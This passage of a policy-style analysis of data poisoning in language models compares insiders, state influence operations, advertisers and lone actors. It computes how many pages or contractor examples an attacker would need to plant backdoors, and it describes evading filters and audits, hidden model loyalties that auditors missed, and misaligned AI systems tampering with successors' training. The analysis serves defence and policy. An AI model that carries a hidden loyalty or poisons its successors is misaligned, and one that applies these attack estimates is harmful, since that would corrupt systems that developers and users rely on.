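| Poisoner | Goal | Access | Main obstacle before publication | Findings that ease it | Evidence so far |
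| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insiders | Revenge, sabotage, or a model that secretly serves someone | Private training data, code and filters | Colleagues might notice; contractors can add only a few examples | Count, persistence | Disrupted training runs and unapproved prompt changes, but no known data poisoning |
| State influence operations | Wide belief in a government's version of events | Their own news outlets and websites; some can recruit or hack an insider | Developers can block known sites; planted beliefs may fade in post-training | Retrieval, access, persistence | Pravda pages in chatbots' search results; leaked Russian plans to target training data |
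| Commercial manipulators | Recommendations for a client | Articles they post or pay others to post | Very little in live search; long delays and fading effects in training | Retrieval, and persistence for long-lived brands | Invented products among chatbots' recommendations |
| Lone actors and small groups | Protest, hoaxes, removal of safeguards, possibly sabotage | Small websites, public code, comments | Few pages, and a belief that the task was hopeless | Access; count mainly as encouragement | Poison Fountain, whose supporters cited the 250-document paper |

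The last column probably understates some actors more than others. Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, warns in a blog post that the record of sabotage may suffer from survivorship bias. Victims don't like to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to advertise, so the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about. This applies strongly to an insider with a working backdoor, but hardly at all to GEO vendors, who advertise, or to protesters, who want attention. The lack of a known insider poisoning case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

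### Who falls between the two thresholds

Whether the low-count result matters to an outsider depends on how many pages the outsider has and what share of them a developer keeps. The following example illustrates this but does not estimate what any real operation could do.

Suppose an outsider fills N pages with poison and a share q of them enters the training data. If N × q is below 250, the attack falls short of the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. If it is above about 155,000, the number of documents implied by the older 0.1% assumption for a 13-billion-parameter model, the outsider already had enough and didn't need the new result. It changes the answer only in between:

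250 < N × q < 155,000

A reader who knew that 0.001% worked in 2024 would put the upper limit at about 1,550 instead. The table gives the number of pages an outsider would need for the result to matter. The lowest rate is the one Graf and colleagues calculated for public comments, and the other two are invented.

| Inclusion rate | Range with the older threshold at 155,000 | Range with the older threshold at 1,550 |
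| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13% | 192,000 to 119 million pages | 192,000 to 1.2 million pages |
| 1% | 25,000 to 15.5 million pages | 25,000 to 155,000 pages |
| 10% | 2,500 to 1.55 million pages | 2,500 to 15,500 pages |

A network with 3.6 million pages, one estimate of the Pravda network's yearly output, gets 36,000 pages into the training data at an inclusion rate of 1%. The result matters to this network because 36,000 pages are far too few under the 0.1% assumption but more than enough if 250 are enough. At 10%, the network gets 360,000 pages in, which is enough even under the 0.1% assumption, so it doesn't need the result. A person with 100 pages gets one page in at 1% and ten at 10%, both fewer than 250.

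At the stricter threshold of 1,550, the network has enough pages at either rate, so the result matters only to much smaller publishers, those with tens of thousands of pages at 1% or a few thousand at 10%.

Even 1% may be too high for the Pravda network. DFRLab found about 40,000 of its English pages in Common Crawl, out of 3.7 million articles in all languages. If a developer's filters kept 5.5% of those pages, the rate Graf and colleagues measured for pages with planted comments, about 2,200 would remain, which is well inside the wider range and just above the narrower one.

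Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in a footnote. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, whose developer has a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. An attacker would have to submit 250,000 documents, or 287 million tokens, for 250 documents to get past the filter. That is only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter caught 99%, 29 million tokens would be enough. These totals are somewhat low, because Banerjee and Aarne assume documents of 1,150 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680. They also assume that 250 documents would still be enough in a model almost 400 times as large as any in the experiment.

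### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that each page is accepted or rejected independently, but developers often accept or reject a whole site. For example, the filters that Graf and colleagues tested include blocklists of web addresses. If each site, rather than each page, has a 1% chance of getting in, someone with 25,000 pages on a single site has a 99% chance of getting nothing in, whereas the calculation gave an expected 250 documents.

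A poisoner can spread this risk across a network of sites. If the 3.6 million pages sit on 150 sites and the developer judges each site separately, the chance that it accepts at least one is 78%, and a single site would supply 24,000 pages. But if the developer recognises the network and blocks all its sites, the chance is close to zero.

Removing duplicates made no difference to the comments in Graf and colleagues' test, but a developer that does so may discard many of the Pravda sites' articles, which are mostly republished from other sources.

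The upper limit rises with the size of the dataset. For 10 trillion tokens, under the 0.1% assumption, an outsider would need about 6 million documents in the dataset, or 600 million pages at an inclusion rate of 1%. Hardly any outsider has that many, so at this size the result would matter to almost every outsider with more than 25,000 pages, provided that 250 documents were still enough, which nobody has tested.

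The lower limit holds only for the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed about 1,000 examples to work reliably. If a pretraining backdoor needed that many documents, an outsider with a 1% inclusion rate would have to publish 100,000 pages. No comparable number exists for planted beliefs or brand preferences, so the same calculation can't be made for them.

An outsider in the right range gains nothing from the result if it would have published the same pages anyway, as the Pravda network probably would have.

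### Do low-count results mainly help outsiders?

Low-count results don't give a new ability to an engineer who can freely edit a dataset, since the engineer can already add as many poisoned examples as the attack needs. For that engineer, a low count mainly means less poison for colleagues to find. The results give few outsiders a new ability either. Only those who have enough pages, want a backdoor, and would have given up had they believed the old number gain one.

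That rules out most propagandists and advertisers, who have no use for a trigger, and most hobbyists, who have too few pages. It leaves two kinds of outsider who could do more than before. One is a sabotage unit or criminal group that controls or can rent tens of thousands of ordinary-looking pages. A sabotage unit might belong to the same government as a propaganda network, but it would do a different job.

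The other is a programmer whose public code developers collect. One filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's faulty code. If a developer collected all of the programmer's files and kept the same share after filtering, about 267 files would put 250 into the dataset. Under the 0.1% assumption, the programmer would have needed about 166,000 files. The programmer has far fewer pages than the Pravda network but gains more from the result, because the inclusion rate is much higher. However, the 250-document experiment did not test poisoned code, so the number of files needed might be quite different.

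An outsider who falls a little short can also use the result as a target. Someone with 10,000 pages and an inclusion rate of 1% would get about 100 documents in, and would know from the result that another 15,000 pages might be enough. Because the number included varies by luck, that total would give only about an even chance of reaching 250, so a cautious attacker would aim for about 28,000 pages in total. Software can write the pages quickly, but the attacker still has to get a crawler to collect them.

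The same reasoning applies to some insiders. For the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two thresholds would be 90 and 9,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000. If reviewers accept 80% of a data contractor's examples, the result matters to anyone who can submit between about 113 and 11,250. One contractor might write a few hundred, which is within that range.

Results showing that poisoning can work with a small number of documents are useful to people who can contribute only a limited amount of text, whether they work inside or outside the company. These include a contractor with a quota and the owner of a medium-sized website, but not the engineer who runs the training.

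### Rankings of who is likely to attack

Banerjee and Aarne give the most explicit ranking, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They consider states the most likely to attack, and insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely, although terrorists have a lower chance of success. Profit-seekers aren't on their list of top threats. They also list AI agents with goals of their own, but don't estimate how likely these are to attack.

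States come first because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations, such as the Triton malware aimed at industrial control systems. Serious legal consequences deter many insiders, but those who act have a better chance of success.

Banerjee and Aarne considered how an attacker might profit by poisoning hedge funds' models to favour certain shares, then buying those shares before the models' recommendations move the market. They thought the payoff too small for the trouble, because nobody can predict how much a model's answers will move trades, regulators look for unusual trading, and the attacker has to time the purchase. Timing is a much smaller problem in live search, where the Chinese vendors who promise to shape chatbots' answers about company earnings can publish just before the earnings are announced.

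Hershkovitz (2026) takes a much broader view in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for an Israeli security institute. He thinks states, state-aligned groups, cybercriminals, corporate competitors, insiders and people with few resources all have plausible ways to poison AI systems. He thinks poisoning is often easier to attempt than a conventional cyberattack, because an attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where a future system will collect it.

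Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks that change the model itself. Hershkovitz also counts manipulation of the outside sources that AI systems consult, so his definition includes a vendor who plants reviews for live search to find. Profit-seekers can therefore be very active poisoners under his definition even if they are unlikely to attack the model itself.

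His examples give limited support for such a wide range of attackers. Two of the four cases in his summary were researchers' demonstrations: the work on Wikipedia and image datasets by Carlini and colleagues, and a 2018 study of dosing models for the drug warfarin. The third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in live conversation in 2016, and the fourth is the Pravda network. None involves a cybercriminal, a corporate competitor or an insider.

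Official assessments are less explicit about who is most likely to attack. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), distinguishes well-funded state-aligned groups from criminals and politically motivated hackers. It also includes insiders, who may do damage simply by using AI tools without permission. But its description of these groups does not rank them, and the assessment covers public bodies that use AI rather than companies that train models.

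Britain's NCSC expects weak security to give more opportunities to "capable state-linked actors and cyber criminals", which it names together. That assessment covers cyber intrusion and excludes influence operations, so it doesn't show how propagandists compare with other poisoners. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies in allied countries published guidance that sorts the risks by how data goes wrong, not by who is responsible. Its categories are problems in the data supply chain, deliberately altered data, and gradual changes in the data a system receives.

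Ranking attackers by resources also changes the order. Banerjee and Aarne propose security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against attackers with about ten people and up to $1 million, such as disgruntled employees, criminal gangs and well-funded terrorists. The highest would protect against states that can put 1,000 people and close to $1 billion into an operation. This places employees in the weakest group, although an employee with permission to edit the data needs hardly any budget. Banerjee and Aarne want to begin with the lowest level because some of the technology needed against top state operations isn't ready. Developers would therefore wait longest for protection against the most capable of the attackers that Banerjee and Aarne consider most likely.

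### Likelihood, gain and harm

None of these rankings measures who gains from publication. A state may be the most likely attacker because it has had the motive, money and staff for years, but for the same reason it may gain little from a paper.

Ranking the four kinds of poisoner by how much the low-count result encourages them almost reverses Banerjee and Aarne's ranking by likelihood. Lone actors and small groups gain the most encouragement, since Poison Fountain is the only project with a documented link to the paper. Insiders gain less encouragement but more practical help, especially contractors. State influence operations gain little because they already publish in bulk and don't want a trigger. Advertisers gain least, except for vendors who can use the low count in a sales pitch.

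Ranking the four kinds of poisoner by the harm they could do gives a third order. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note that considers the worst cases, suggests that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on by tampering with its successors' training, until all of a company's most powerful systems served the same person.

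Forethought is most worried about loyalties, including those that stay hidden until someone enters a password. It is much less worried about a password that only removes a model's safeguards, but thinks this may be harder to prevent. It considers attacks by foreign powers with advanced hacking skills, company employees and misaligned AI systems, but doesn't mention advertisers or hobbyists.

In January 2026, Forethought believed that testers could probably catch a secret loyalty just by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger's experiment in May weakens that view, because their auditors failed to detect a model's loyalty to a politician unless they knew the politician's name. But that loyalty was much narrower than the kind Forethought fears most, so the model had fewer chances to reveal it.

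Insiders and states with stolen access therefore rank highest for harm. An influence operation does less damage to each person but can reach many people. Most lone actors and advertisers rank lower, although a lone saboteur who got an AI agent to run harmful commands could do serious damage, as could a seller of fake medicine.

One can combine the three measures in a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

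A publication can raise the first two factors but usually not the third. The numbers below are invented to show how the orders can differ.

| Attacker | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State, before publication | 10 | 20% | 100 | 200 |
| State, after publication | 10 | 21% | 100 | 210 |
| Lone actors, before publication | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |
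| Lone actors, after publication | 100 | 0.2% | 10 | 2 |

Publication multiplies the expected harm from lone actors by 20, the largest proportional gain of the four kinds, but this adds only 1.9 units. Most of the added harm comes from the state, where a 5% increase in expected harm amounts to 10 units.

The result depends heavily on the lone actors' chance of success. If an access paper raised it to 2% instead of 0.2%, their expected harm would reach 20 and they would account for most of the increase. Encouragement becomes much more dangerous once people have a reliable way to get text into the data.

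### Where defenders gain most

Defenders also read the papers, and the same paper can help them much more against one kind of poisoner than another.

Defenders gain most from published results against people who write on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Website owners can require a login or limit how fast people post. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so safer default settings in WordPress could prevent much of this poisoning. None of these measures would stop a poisoner who owns the website.

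Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating pages with new user comments as riskier. These checks could expose a sudden wave of planted comments on old pages, but they would do little against a news site, where new articles appear every day.

Filters stop small publishers more easily than large ones. A filter that catches 99.9% of poison would raise the number of documents an attacker needs to submit from 250 to 250,000, which is too many for most hobbyists but manageable for a large network. Banerjee and Aarne present this filter as a warning, because even it lets some poison through. They also point out that real filters remove good text. If theirs wrongly discarded 1% of the clean data, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

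An insider can remove the advantage that Souly and colleagues argue defenders get from moving second. An employee who knows the filters, or adds examples after the inspection, effectively moves second instead. Forethought therefore suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits and filters from most of their own staff. An insider can practise evading a published audit method, but publication also helps smaller developers who might not have designed such an audit themselves.

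Forethought suspected in January that leading companies did not reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another. If an insider can do that, poisoning papers are of little use to either side, because swapping in a disloyal model is probably easier than poisoning the real one. Once companies prevent swaps, an insider has more reason to poison the model and more use for the research. A paper can therefore become more useful to an insider after publication because companies have improved their security against swaps.

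Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This should help against an insider at one company, whose changes affect only that company's models. It is less reliable against poisoned web pages, because several developers may have collected the same pages.

Some warnings don't have to be public. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise mock attacks on AI developers, keep the detailed results classified so they don't guide attackers, and share anonymised lessons with the companies that take part. They also want a centre where developers and intelligence agencies can exchange information about attacks. They warn that existing exemptions from competition law may not cover companies that share details of data poisoning, so the government would have to create one that does.

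Private sharing would work best for large American developers defending against foreign states, because these developers already have security teams and contacts in government. It could leave out the developers of smaller models. Graf and colleagues think poisoning may be especially easy in languages with little text online, where an attacker can fill a larger share of the data. They also note that developers help attackers when they release their data and filtering tools. A university team building an open model for a small language faces both problems, and may learn about a new attack only if somebody publishes it.
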